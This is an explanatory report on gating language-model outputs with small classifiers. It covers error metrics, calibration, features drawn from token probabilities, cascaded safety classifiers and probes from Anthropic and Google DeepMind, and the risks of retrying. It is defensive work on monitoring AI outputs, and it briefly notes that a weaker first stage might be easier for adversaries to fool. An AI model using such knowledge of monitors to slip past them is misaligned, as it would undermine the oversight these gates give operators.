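# Filtering language model outputs with random forests and other lightweight classifiers

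## What an output gate is and how its errors are counted

An output gate is a small program that checks a language model's answers before they reach the people or software that use them. The language model, or base model, answers a prompt, and its weights (the numbers set by training) stay unchanged. The gate estimates how likely the answer is to be bad, then releases it, withholds it or sends it for a further check. The operator defines beforehand what counts as bad, such as a false statement, a wrong figure copied from an invoice or a reply in a broken format. A gate can err by releasing a bad answer or by flagging a good one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fabrication the gate misses can harm users and institutions, while a false alarm uses up human reviewers' limited time.

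Every gate computes a few features v(x, y) from the prompt x and the answer y, such as the answer's length and the probabilities the base model gave to its words. A classifier, such as a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), turns those features into a score g(v) from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is bad. The gate takes a set action, such as withholding the answer, when g(v) ≥ t, where t is a threshold. An answer that scores 0.62 is withheld if t is 0.5 but released if t is 0.7.

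Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give a formal version. Their function takes the prompt and the response and predicts how well the response would score against the true answer. Training needs true answers; use does not. The function depends on the particular response as well as the question, because a model that samples its text may answer "Paris" twice and "London" the third time, and only the third answer deserves a bad score. (Theirs runs the other way, with high values for good responses.)

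### Why leave the base model alone

Often the operator has no choice, because many companies offer their models only through an API, a web interface that accepts prompts and returns text. Pawar and colleagues note that such interfaces sometimes also return token probabilities, but not hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its output. Liu and colleagues sort access into three levels. White-box access includes the hidden states, and grey-box access includes only the output probabilities. With black-box access, the operator sees only text and must run a second, open model over it to obtain features. Pawar and colleagues, however, use "black-box" for an API that does return probabilities.

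Training time is another reason to use a separate filter. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on trivia questions, using Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One retrained the model by reinforcement learning to either answer or say that it did not know, and the other froze the model and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours in total and three selector runs took 1.9, though the training budgets were not matched. The selector released 30.9% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on the model's own adjusted confidence released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. The variations in reinforcement learning tested gave no consistent gain. These results are good evidence for separating answering from selecting, but weaker evidence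 for small classifiers, because the selector was itself a fine-tuned copy of the 14-billion-parameter model and much larger than a random forest.

Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025), a survey, mentions an "alignment tax", in which training a model to be fairer, for example, may make it worse on unfamiliar inputs. A gate cannot have that effect, because it leaves the base model unchanged. An engineer can compare a new gate with the old one on stored outputs and put the old one back if the new one does worse. Because the gate is separate from the model, an operator can also add one to a model already in service. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) claims this advantage for a small classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states, though that design requires white-box access.

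A gate cannot improve an answer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the account of IBM's quiz-playing computer, illustrates this with two imaginary systems that both get 40% of questions right. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so if it answers only the half of the questions on which its confidence is highest, 80% of its answers are right. The second has meaningless estimates and stays at 40% however few questions it answers. Yet out of 100 questions, the first system still has only 40 right answers. When the base model is weak on a task, even a useful gate may leave little worth releasing. Terven and colleagues also ran their selector on NQ-Open, a question set on which the base model did far worse. The selector cut the share of wrong answers among those released from 63.6% to 43.0%, but under a scoring rule that penalised mistakes, the system still did worse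 than one that never answered.

### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

Several of the features that take the least compute come from the probabilities a language model assigns as it generates text. The model writes one token at a time, and a token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and all the previous tokens, and a sampling rule picks one. APIs usually report the logarithm of the chosen token's probability, called the token log-probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 becomes −0.11, 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.61, so a value near zero means that the model gave the token a probability near 1.

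Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. A long answer can have a low total probability even when each token is likely. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of about 0.6%. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens avoids this penalty for length.

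The log-probability describes the one token that the model produced. Entropy describes the spread of the alternatives. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on over the possible next tokens, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy H is 0.17. If all four have 0.25, H is 1.39, the highest value possible with four options. High entropy at a position means the model could easily have written something else there.

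APIs rarely return the full list of alternative tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as vendors whose APIs return log-probabilities, and *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Pawar and colleagues asked for five candidates per token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. *Certain but not Probable?* uses a common fix, which is to combine all the missing tokens into a single "other" token so that the probabilities sum to 1. This makes the entropy slightly too low, because many alternatives are counted as one. A single candidate leaves hardly any spread to measure. It is worth checking what the API returns before collecting data for a gate based on entropy.

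A more basic limit is that token probabilities measure how predictable the wording was to the model, which is related to truth but not the same. Pawar and colleagues looked at questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the cases with a false answer had lower token uncertainty than the median case with a good answer, which made those false answers look more reliable than that median case.

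### The error measures on one example

Suppose the base model writes 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are bad. The gate flags 120 outputs, of which 80 are bad. Throughout, the bad output is the positive class, the thing the gate is looking for. The four possible outcomes make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good | 40 | 860 | 900 |
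| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these numbers.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How many flagged outputs are bad? | 80 / 120 | 67% | positive predictive value |
| Recall | How many bad outputs does the gate flag? | 80 / 100 | 80% | true positive rate, sensitivity |
| False positive rate | How many good outputs does the gate flag? | 40 / 900 | 4.4% | false alarm rate |
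| Coverage | How many outputs go out? | 880 / 1,000 | 88% | percent answered |
| Released error rate | How many released outputs are bad? | 20 / 880 | 2.3% | selective risk |

Without the gate the error rate was 10%, so the gate has cut it by more than three quarters, but it also held back 12% of the outputs, a third of which were fine. The table deliberately leaves out plain accuracy, the share of outputs that the gate sorts correctly, because a gate that flags nothing would score 90%, not far below this gate's 94%.

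Precision depends heavily on how common bad outputs are, while recall and the false positive rate do not in themselves depend on it. If the same gate is used on a task where only 10 outputs in 1,000 are bad, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same, it flags 8 bad outputs and 44 good ones, and its precision drops from 67% to 15%. A precision figure from someone else's benchmark is therefore of little use without knowing the share of bad outputs in that benchmark.

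The released error rate should be reported with coverage, the share of answers that the gate releases. At the stricter of the two thresholds that Terven and colleagues tested, the filter built on the model's own confidence had a released error rate of zero, but it released only two of 2,000 answers. At the same threshold, their selector released 20.9% of answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Most people would find the selector more useful.

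A similar error rate divides the number of wrong released outputs by all outputs instead of by released outputs. In the worked example it is 20 / 1,000, or 2.0%, close to the 2.3% above because coverage is high. The two rates differ much more for the selector just mentioned, where 11.3% of the released answers were wrong but only 2.4% of all questions led to a wrong released answer. Some statistical guarantees concern the smaller rate, although a user who sees only released answers experiences the larger one.

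Papers also disagree about which class is positive, which changes the meaning of terms such as precision. Like this report, Pawar and colleagues treat the hallucination, a fabricated or false answer, as positive. Ferrucci and colleagues define precision as the share of given answers that are right, so the gate in the example would have a precision of 860 / 880, or 98%, instead of the 67% in the table. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who compares them across papers will badly misjudge one of the systems. "Coverage" can also mislead, since Pawar and colleagues at one point write of hallucination coverage where they mean recall. The quickest way to tell which definition a paper uses is to find the denominator.

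### Ranking and calibration

The measures so far describe a gate at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the score without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting one half. For example, if two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six bad-good pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Terven and colleagues compute AUROC with the correct answer as the positive class. Reversing both the score and the class leaves AUROC unchanged because the same pairs are still ranked correctly.

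The best of 13 methods that Pawar and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4 reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81, depending on the dataset. The worked example is optimistic by comparison, because straight lines from its single operating point to the two corners of the curve already enclose an area of 0.88. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all good outputs, so Pawar and colleagues also report recall at false positive rates from 1% to 15%.

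A gate can rank outputs well even when its scores are poor estimates of probability. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 turn out to be bad. Halving every score in the small example leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches nothing. Calibrated scores can also be useless for ranking. If a tenth of all outputs are bad, a gate that gives every output a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate bad outputs from good ones.

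An experiment by Terven and colleagues shows that calibration can improve while ranking stays the same. They fitted a logistic curve on 500 held-out questions to map the base model's confidence in its answers to a probability. The AUROC stayed at 0.779, because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the answers. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), improved from 0.314 to 0.189. With the same nominal thresholds, the filter on raw confidence released 71.0% of answers, 35.7% of them wrong, while the recalibrated filter released 20.2%, 23.0% of them wrong. A different cut-off on the raw confidence would have released the same answers as the recalibrated filter, so calibration matters when someone wants to read the threshold as a probability, for example to set it according to how harmful each kind of error is. The Brier score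 is an imperfect test of calibration, because it also improves when the scores separate right from wrong answers better. Terven and colleagues' learned selector, which ranked answers better (AUROC 0.852), also had the lower Brier score.

### Origins of the reject option

Machines that can decline to answer predate machine learning on text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters and added a "rejection channel" to the channels for each character. The system computes the expected loss of every possible reading and of refusing to read, counting a misreading as worse than a refusal, and picks the option with the lowest loss. Chow's 1970 paper reduced this to a rule that Fukunaga and Kessell restate in an article in the reprint volume *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977): reject whenever the most probable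 class is still too likely to be wrong. Both of Chow's papers assume that the probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what a system can achieve when it must learn from examples. They defined a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a function that accepts or rejects each input, and measured it by its coverage and its error rate on accepted inputs. They also proved that applying a threshold to a confidence score, which is the usual practice and what an output gate does, is not the optimal way to select when the labels contain no noise and the system must never err. Labels for language model outputs are seldom that clean, so the result is more a caution than an objection. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), where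 the user sets a tolerable error rate and the method looks for the highest coverage that stays within it. The closest engineering precedent is Watson, which had to answer about 70% of Jeopardy! questions, with more than 80% of its answers right, in roughly three seconds each. Its components attached features and confidences to every candidate answer, a trained model combined them into one number, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if that number was high enough.

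## Where to place the gate and what to do when it fires

A gate can act before, during or after the base model generates its answer. The later it acts, the more evidence it has and the less computation it can save. Before generation, it has only the prompt and any other data the application holds, such as the user's recent activity. During generation, it can also use the tokens written so far and their probabilities. The answer's total length, average log-probability and format validity are available only after the last token.

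### Before the answer exists

Blocking a request at this point saves all the computation needed to write the answer. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, put such a gate in a code editor plugin that suggests code as people program. The gate uses typing speed, pauses, undo commands, error counts and the programmer's record of accepting earlier suggestions, but not the prompt. They trained it on 2,318 suggestions, of which programmers had accepted 426. Several tree-based classifiers, including a balanced random forest, performed about equally well, and they deployed CatBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

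Over four months the gate suppressed about 35% of calls to the language model, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. The gate can't explain all of that rise. Programmers used to accept about 18 suggestions per 100 requests, so if the gate dropped 35 of those requests without losing any accepted suggestions, the rate would rise only to 28%. Something else probably changed too, and that possibility is hard to rule out in a before-and-after comparison with nine active developers. Researchers have also built a clinical filter that acts before generation.

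The gate gets more information if it runs after the base model has processed the prompt but before it writes an answer. By then the model has computed a logit, the raw number behind a probability, for every possible first token. A model trained to refuse harmful requests tends to give words like "Sorry" higher logits after a toxic prompt, even if it would choose another word. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (NeurIPS 2024) converts these logits to log-odds and feeds them to a sparse logistic regression, a weighted sum in which training pushes most weights to zero. On ToxicChat, a test set with 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic prompts, the regression caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while LlamaGuard, a language model fine-tuned for moderation, caught 5.3%. These recall figures are rough estimates because 0.1% is only about five harmless prompts, but the lead was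 also large at a rate of 1% (81.2% against 49.7%).

These results are dated, since the main experiments used Llama 2 and the competing moderators are from the same period. The method also did worse with base models that had weaker safety training, and with prompts unlike its training data. On a second dataset, the version trained on ToxicChat caught 31.3% of toxic prompts at the 0.1% setting, while a version trained on that dataset's own prompts caught 66.9%. The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary, but some commercial APIs return only 20 candidates. Because it judges the prompt, it can't catch a false answer to a harmless question.

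### While the model is writing

Stopping an answer halfway saves the rest of the computation and keeps the rest of the text from the reader. If the application shows text as it arrives, though, the reader has already seen the beginning.

Such a gate is hard to train because the label usually describes the whole exchange, while the gate has to score every unfinished version of it. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 0.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a gate of this kind built at Anthropic, solves the problem with a loss function that puts most of its weight on the positions where the score is already high. The gate can then give the opening a low score with little penalty in training.

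They also averaged the gate's output over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token would not stop an answer. Repeated checking makes this important. If a gate made 500 independent checks on an answer, a false positive rate of 0.01% per check would become almost 5% per answer. Neighbouring checks are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it is the rate per answer that users experience. (Some methods can stop generation at a guaranteed false alarm rate.)

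The Anthropic gate reads hidden states. An operator whose API streams token log-probabilities could keep a running average of those instead.

### After the full answer

Waiting for the complete answer gives the gate the most information, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished and the gate has run. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured how much the extra information helps. They used two weeks of records from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code when the programmer pauses, covering 535 programmers and 168,807 suggestions. A bad output here is a suggestion that the programmer would reject.

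Their classifier, XGBoost, also builds trees in sequence. Its AUROC was 0.631 when it used only the code so far and the session history. Adding features of the suggestion, such as its length and Copilot's reported confidence, raised the AUROC to 0.795.

Mozannar and colleagues used both versions in one filter. The version without the suggestion decides alone if its predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, Copilot writes the suggestion and the version with the suggestion decides. On held-out sessions, the filter hid 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. It also avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions.

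Programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data, which makes a precision of 94.7% less impressive. These figures imply that the filter caught about 31% of the unwanted suggestions and hid about 6% of the wanted ones. A more aggressive setting, which generated every suggestion before deciding whether to show it, hid 52.9% of them with a precision of 91.3%, which means it caught about 62% of the unwanted suggestions but hid a fifth of the wanted ones. The acceptance rate among the suggestions still shown would rise from 22.5% to about 38%. The paper gives 45.6%, which Mozannar and colleagues expected to be too high.

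All of this comes from past records, so it doesn't show that programmers would have finished sooner. A rejected suggestion may also have given a programmer a useful idea.

The same paper derives a rule for when hiding a suggestion saves time. The filter should show a suggestion only if the probability of acceptance is above

P* = (time to read it + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code after rejecting − time to edit after accepting).

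If reading takes 5 seconds, waiting 1, writing the code by hand 40 and editing an accepted suggestion 10, then P* is 6/30, or 0.2, and the filter should hide a suggestion only when the probability of rejection is above 0.8. Mozannar and colleagues could not apply the rule directly because these times are hard to predict. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variance. They instead used fixed thresholds tuned on separate validation data.

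### What to do with a flagged answer

The best action when the gate fires depends on how much harm a false alarm does and whether anyone is waiting for the answer. The gate in the earlier example flags 120 of 1,000 outputs, of which 80 are bad and 40 are false alarms.

Withholding all 120 loses the 40 good ones, which matters more when a customer's question goes unanswered than when a programmer misses a code suggestion. The programmer can keep typing, and Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that brings a hidden suggestion back.

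Adding a warning keeps the 40 good answers, but the 80 bad ones still go out. The warning helps only if readers check the answers that carry it. If the output goes straight into another program, the warning does nothing unless that program acts on it.

Sending flagged answers to a person works well at low volume. At three minutes each, reviewing 120 answers takes six hours. A reviewer who made no mistakes would restore the 40 good answers and stop the 80 bad ones, though the 20 bad answers that the gate missed would still go out. A gate can also combine actions by using two thresholds, for example by sending answers that score from 0.4 to 0.8 to a reviewer and withholding any that score higher.

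### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger check

A slower, more accurate classifier can take the reviewer's place. A false alarm from the small gate then leads to an extra check instead of a lost answer, so the operator can lower the gate's threshold. Suppose the gate now flags 95 of the 100 bad outputs and 180 of the 900 good ones. Withholding a fifth of all good answers would be intolerable if the gate were used alone, but here it only sends the 275 flagged outputs to the slower classifier. If that classifier flags 80 of the 95 bad outputs and 9 of the 180 good ones, recall stays at 80% and precision rises from 67% to 90%. The slower classifier runs 275 times instead of 1,000. It never checks the five bad outputs that the small gate cleared, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the small gate's.

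Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied this design at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They wanted to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons without running a second large model on every prompt. Their classifiers read only the prompt, partly because input makes up most of such a system's tokens. They reused the base model's computation in two ways. One was a probe, a logistic regression on the model's hidden states. The other was a retrained copy of the model's last layer, run on top of the base model's earlier layers. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The second stage was a full-size model trained as a classifier.

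The cost of the system is

total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two,

where f is the share of harmless prompts that stage one passes on. Harmful prompts are so rare in normal traffic that the formula leaves them out. The paper puts the best probe at 0.1% of the base model's computation and the retrained layer at 4.25%. (Both numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the true ones confidential.) If stage two costs as much as the base model and f is 5%, the total is 5.1% with the probe and 9.25% with the retrained layer, compared with 100% for running stage two on everything.

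The accuracy measure was a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the base model. The best probe, which takes the highest point of a running average, was about as good as a separate classifier that used 2% as much. A simpler probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt.

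Using the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold compared with running the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of accuracy. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the large classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage screened out more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They had not tested the system against people trying to get past it, who might find the weaker stage easier to fool.

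The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in 2026 also reads the answer. The probe scores every exchange during generation, and an exchange with a high score goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They compared four designs:

| Design | Relative computation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
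| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Staging accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8, since an updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. In that design, the small first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, which ran on about 10% of traffic. The small classifier therefore accounted for 77% of the total compute. Once few cases reach the second stage, most of the remaining savings must come from the first, and replacing the small classifier with a probe cut compute by another factor of eight.

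In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system refused 0.05%. Refusing every escalated exchange would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. The final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the two stages' scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a second threshold in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which tested a probe on prompts that might seek help with cyberattacks. The system clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the cases in between to a Gemini model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Gemini for every prompt. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the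 saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Flagging high scores immediately makes sense if the small gate is nearly always right about them. Otherwise, it is safer to let only the stronger check block an answer.

Both companies' probes need hidden states. An operator with only API access could instead use a random forest on length and log-probabilities as stage one and a language model as stage two. The cost formula is the same, but the operator would need to measure the forest's recall at a low threshold separately.

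The stronger check has to add new information. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote can make things worse. If a wrong answer has a 60% chance of fooling the judge each time, a majority vote over many calls will almost always accept it. Iyengar proves that, in the limit of many drafts, voting lowers the precision of acceptance when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

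### The danger of retrying

Retrying seems attractive because it costs only another draft and the user may still get an answer. But each new draft is also another chance for a bad answer to slip through. Suppose that 95% of the drafts for a hard prompt are bad, and that the gate has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. For one draft,

- the chance of releasing a bad answer is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%;
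- the chance of releasing a good answer is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%;
- the chance of releasing nothing is 85.75%.

Now let the system retry until the gate releases something or the limit is reached. If the drafts are independent, the chance that N drafts all fail to pass is 0.8575 to the power N. Iyengar gives the general formula. If a is the chance that a draft is good and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of delivering a good answer is

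(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Replacing a with the chance that a draft is bad and passes gives the chance of delivering a bad answer. Here s is 0.1425.

| Maximum drafts | Bad answer delivered | Good answer delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 12.3% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 52.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

The gate performs equally well on every draft. Allowing more drafts makes it release one far more often, but two thirds of those it releases for this prompt are still bad.

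Retrying also raises the error rate among released answers when prompts vary in difficulty. In an equal mix of these hard prompts and easy ones for which only 5% of drafts are bad, 9.5% of released answers are bad with one draft per prompt, and about 30% are bad with up to ten. The easy prompts mostly pass the first time, so nearly all the extra answers come from the hard ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) described the same effect in code generation, with unit tests as the gate. Easy tasks passed within a few attempts, and the remaining hard ones produced more code that passed the tests but was wrong. Once the scoring penalized such code, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

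Real drafts are often not independent. If the model wrote the same draft every time, the gate would always make the same decision, and the risk would stay at 9.5%. Similar drafts also make retrying less useful. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The estimate based on the model's actual success rate for each problem was 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

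A flag is evidence about the prompt as well as the draft. In the equal mixture of easy and hard prompts, a prompt whose first draft is flagged has a 90% chance of being hard. One retry is reasonable when the fault is largely random, such as a missing bracket in structured output. After a second flag, it is usually better to withhold the answer or pass it to a different check. Estimates of the error rate among released answers should come from the complete process, including retries.

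### Choosing a candidate and accepting it

An operator can also generate several drafts at once and pick the one with the lowest score, a method called best-of-n. This only compares drafts for the same prompt, so the operator still needs a gate to check whether the best one is good enough.

A classifier can be good at choosing the best draft for a prompt but bad at deciding whether to release it, or the reverse. Suppose a gate stops drafts that score above 0.5, and two drafts for a hard prompt score 0.7 and 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores does not change which draft wins, but the gate now releases a draft that it would have stopped. *Poolwise* (2026) makes the general point about reward models, which score answers by quality. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every best-of-n choice the same but can change every decision that compares answers across prompts. *When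 LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which the best of four candidates has a quality of 0.90 but the judge gives all four the same top score. The choice is therefore random, and the expected quality is 0.74. The same judge could still be good at telling prompts with good answers from prompts with bad ones, which is what a gate needs.

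A good gate can also select code suggestions that are too short to be useful. Mozannar and colleagues cut off correct solutions to 164 programming problems at every possible length and selected the fragment that an acceptance model scored highest. When the prompt already contained some lines of the solution, the selected fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 of them it was a single token. Programmers are more likely to accept a short fragment because it has less room for mistakes, but a single token saves them hardly any work.

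One remedy, proposed in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), is to train a reward model on the choices of people who could reject every candidate. Rejection has a reward of zero, so the sign of a candidate's reward indicates whether it is acceptable, and candidates can still be compared by their rewards.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference*, tested a random forest that chose among 12 alternative answers to each question. They generated the alternatives by switching off some of the base model's internal activations while it wrote, without changing its weights. The forest ranked the alternatives and always returned the top one. Over 10,044 questions from eight datasets, its choices scored 0.39 percentage points higher on average than the model's ordinary answers, while a linear ranker's scored 0.12 points lower. The forest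 replaced 151 wrong answers with right ones and 57 right answers with wrong ones, compared with 129 and 61 for the linear ranker.

The forest scored higher in all five cross-validation folds, but Xu and colleagues conclude that their data do not establish a significant benefit. They used one base model and one split of the data, and did not test the difference between the two rankers statistically. Some of the forest's features may also arrive too late for a live decision. The forest had to pick one of the 12 alternatives even when all of them were worse than the ordinary answer. Xu and colleagues describe, but did not test, a fuller design in which a separate acceptance step can reject the top-ranked alternative and return the ordinary answer.

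## Choosing simple features

A useful feature helps predict whether an answer is bad, and the gate can compute it before the decision is due. Most simple features belong to one of six families.

| Family | Example | What the gate needs | When the value exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | tokens in the answer, valid JSON or not | the text | after the last token |
| Token probability and entropy | mean and maximum of −log p | log-probabilities; entropy also needs the alternatives | running values during generation, final ones after it |
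| Margin | gap between the two likeliest tokens | at least two candidates per token | as above |
| Disagreement | semantic entropy | several answers to the same prompt | after the slowest repeat |
| Source overlap | share of answer words found in the source | the source text | as token probabilities |
| Context | user role, document type | the application's own records | before generation |

### Length and format

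Length takes almost no compute to measure, but its usefulness depends on the task. Pawar and colleagues found it was the strongest signal on SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are short phrases from a paragraph, so a long answer is suspicious. They warn that this may reflect the test's format more than a general property of false answers. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) pooled ten kinds of task, from summaries to mathematics, and found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

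Format checks suit structured output. They include whether the answer parses, whether the model stopped because it reached the token limit, and how many required fields are empty. When the model stops at the token limit, the answer is often incomplete, whatever its probabilities.

### Summaries of token probability

An answer has as many log-probabilities as tokens, but a random forest needs a fixed number of inputs. The usual solution is to summarise. Liu and colleagues list 20 such features, ten for the answer and the same ten for the prompt. Take a five-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.85:

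| Quantity at each token | Summaries | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | maximum, minimum, mean, standard deviation | not computable without the alternatives |
| Negative log-probability, −log p | maximum, minimum, mean, standard deviation | 1.20, 0.05, 0.35, 0.48 |
| Probability, p | mean, standard deviation | 0.76, 0.26 |

(Liu and colleagues call the second row "likelihood", so their "Max Likelihood" belongs to the *least* likely token.)

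The mean of 0.35 doesn't reveal the weak token, because five tokens with probability 0.705 each would have the same mean. Their maximum, however, would be 0.35 instead of 1.20. The difference matters if the token at 0.3 is the year in a date. In longer answers, a single weak token affects the mean even less. If the other 49 tokens in a 50-token answer had probability 0.9, the mean would be 0.13, compared with 0.11 if all 50 did.

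The maximum has the opposite fault, because a long answer has more chances to contain a harmless but unlikely word. Suppose 2% of the tokens in good answers have a probability of 0.3 or less, independently of each other. Then about 10% of good five-token answers contain at least one such token, compared with 87% of good 100-token answers. A gate that uses the maximum should therefore also use the answer's length as a feature, so that the forest can learn a different cut-off for long answers. Another option is a percentile, such as the 95th, which only the least likely 5% of tokens exceed.

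Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, give a reason to keep the extremes. Using answers in which annotators had marked every fabricated passage, they measured how well token entropy separated fabricated tokens from the rest. The AUROC was nearly 0.8 for the first token of a fabricated passage but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones. Once a model has written a wrong first name, for example, a matching surname is easy to predict. The median fabricated passage was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model, so an average over the passage consists mostly of tokens with hardly any signal. The models were Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, and the strength of the first-token signal varied a lot between answers.

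The ten prompt features measure how unusual the question is, based on the probabilities the model assigns to it. They can't be computed from an API that reports log-probabilities only for its answers. Liu and colleagues found that features of the question alone predicted errors less well than features that included the answer.

Multiple-choice answers need fewer features. For questions with options A to D, Liu and colleagues use the four options' probabilities, sorted in descending order, and the entropy of those probabilities. Sorting stops the classifier from learning that, say, option C was often wrong in the training data.

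### Margins and the order of the tokens

The margin at a token is the log-probability of the most likely candidate minus that of the second most likely. If a model gives a digit a probability of 0.30 and the second candidate 0.28, the margin is 0.07. If the second candidate has 0.02, the margin is 2.7. The chosen token's log-probability is the same in both cases, but only the first is a near tie. Pawar and colleagues suggest that margins help with amounts on handwritten cheques, where misreading a 1 as a 7 makes the answer wrong but leaves the rest of the text unchanged. For such a task it makes sense to compute the minimum margin over the digits alone. In running prose, many near ties are only choices between synonyms.

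None of these summaries records where in the answer the uncertainty occurred. Shapiro and colleagues tested whether the order matters. Their detector gets the log-probabilities of 20 candidates for every token, plus five derived values:

- the mean of the 20 log-probabilities;
- the rank of the chosen token;
- the entropy of the candidates;
- the entropy of the candidates without the chosen token;
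- the change, from one token to the next, in the entropy between the chosen token and its strongest rival.

A small recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.670, compared with 0.430 for a logistic regression and 0.418 for XGBoost, which both received only summaries of the sequence. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for bad and good outputs, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

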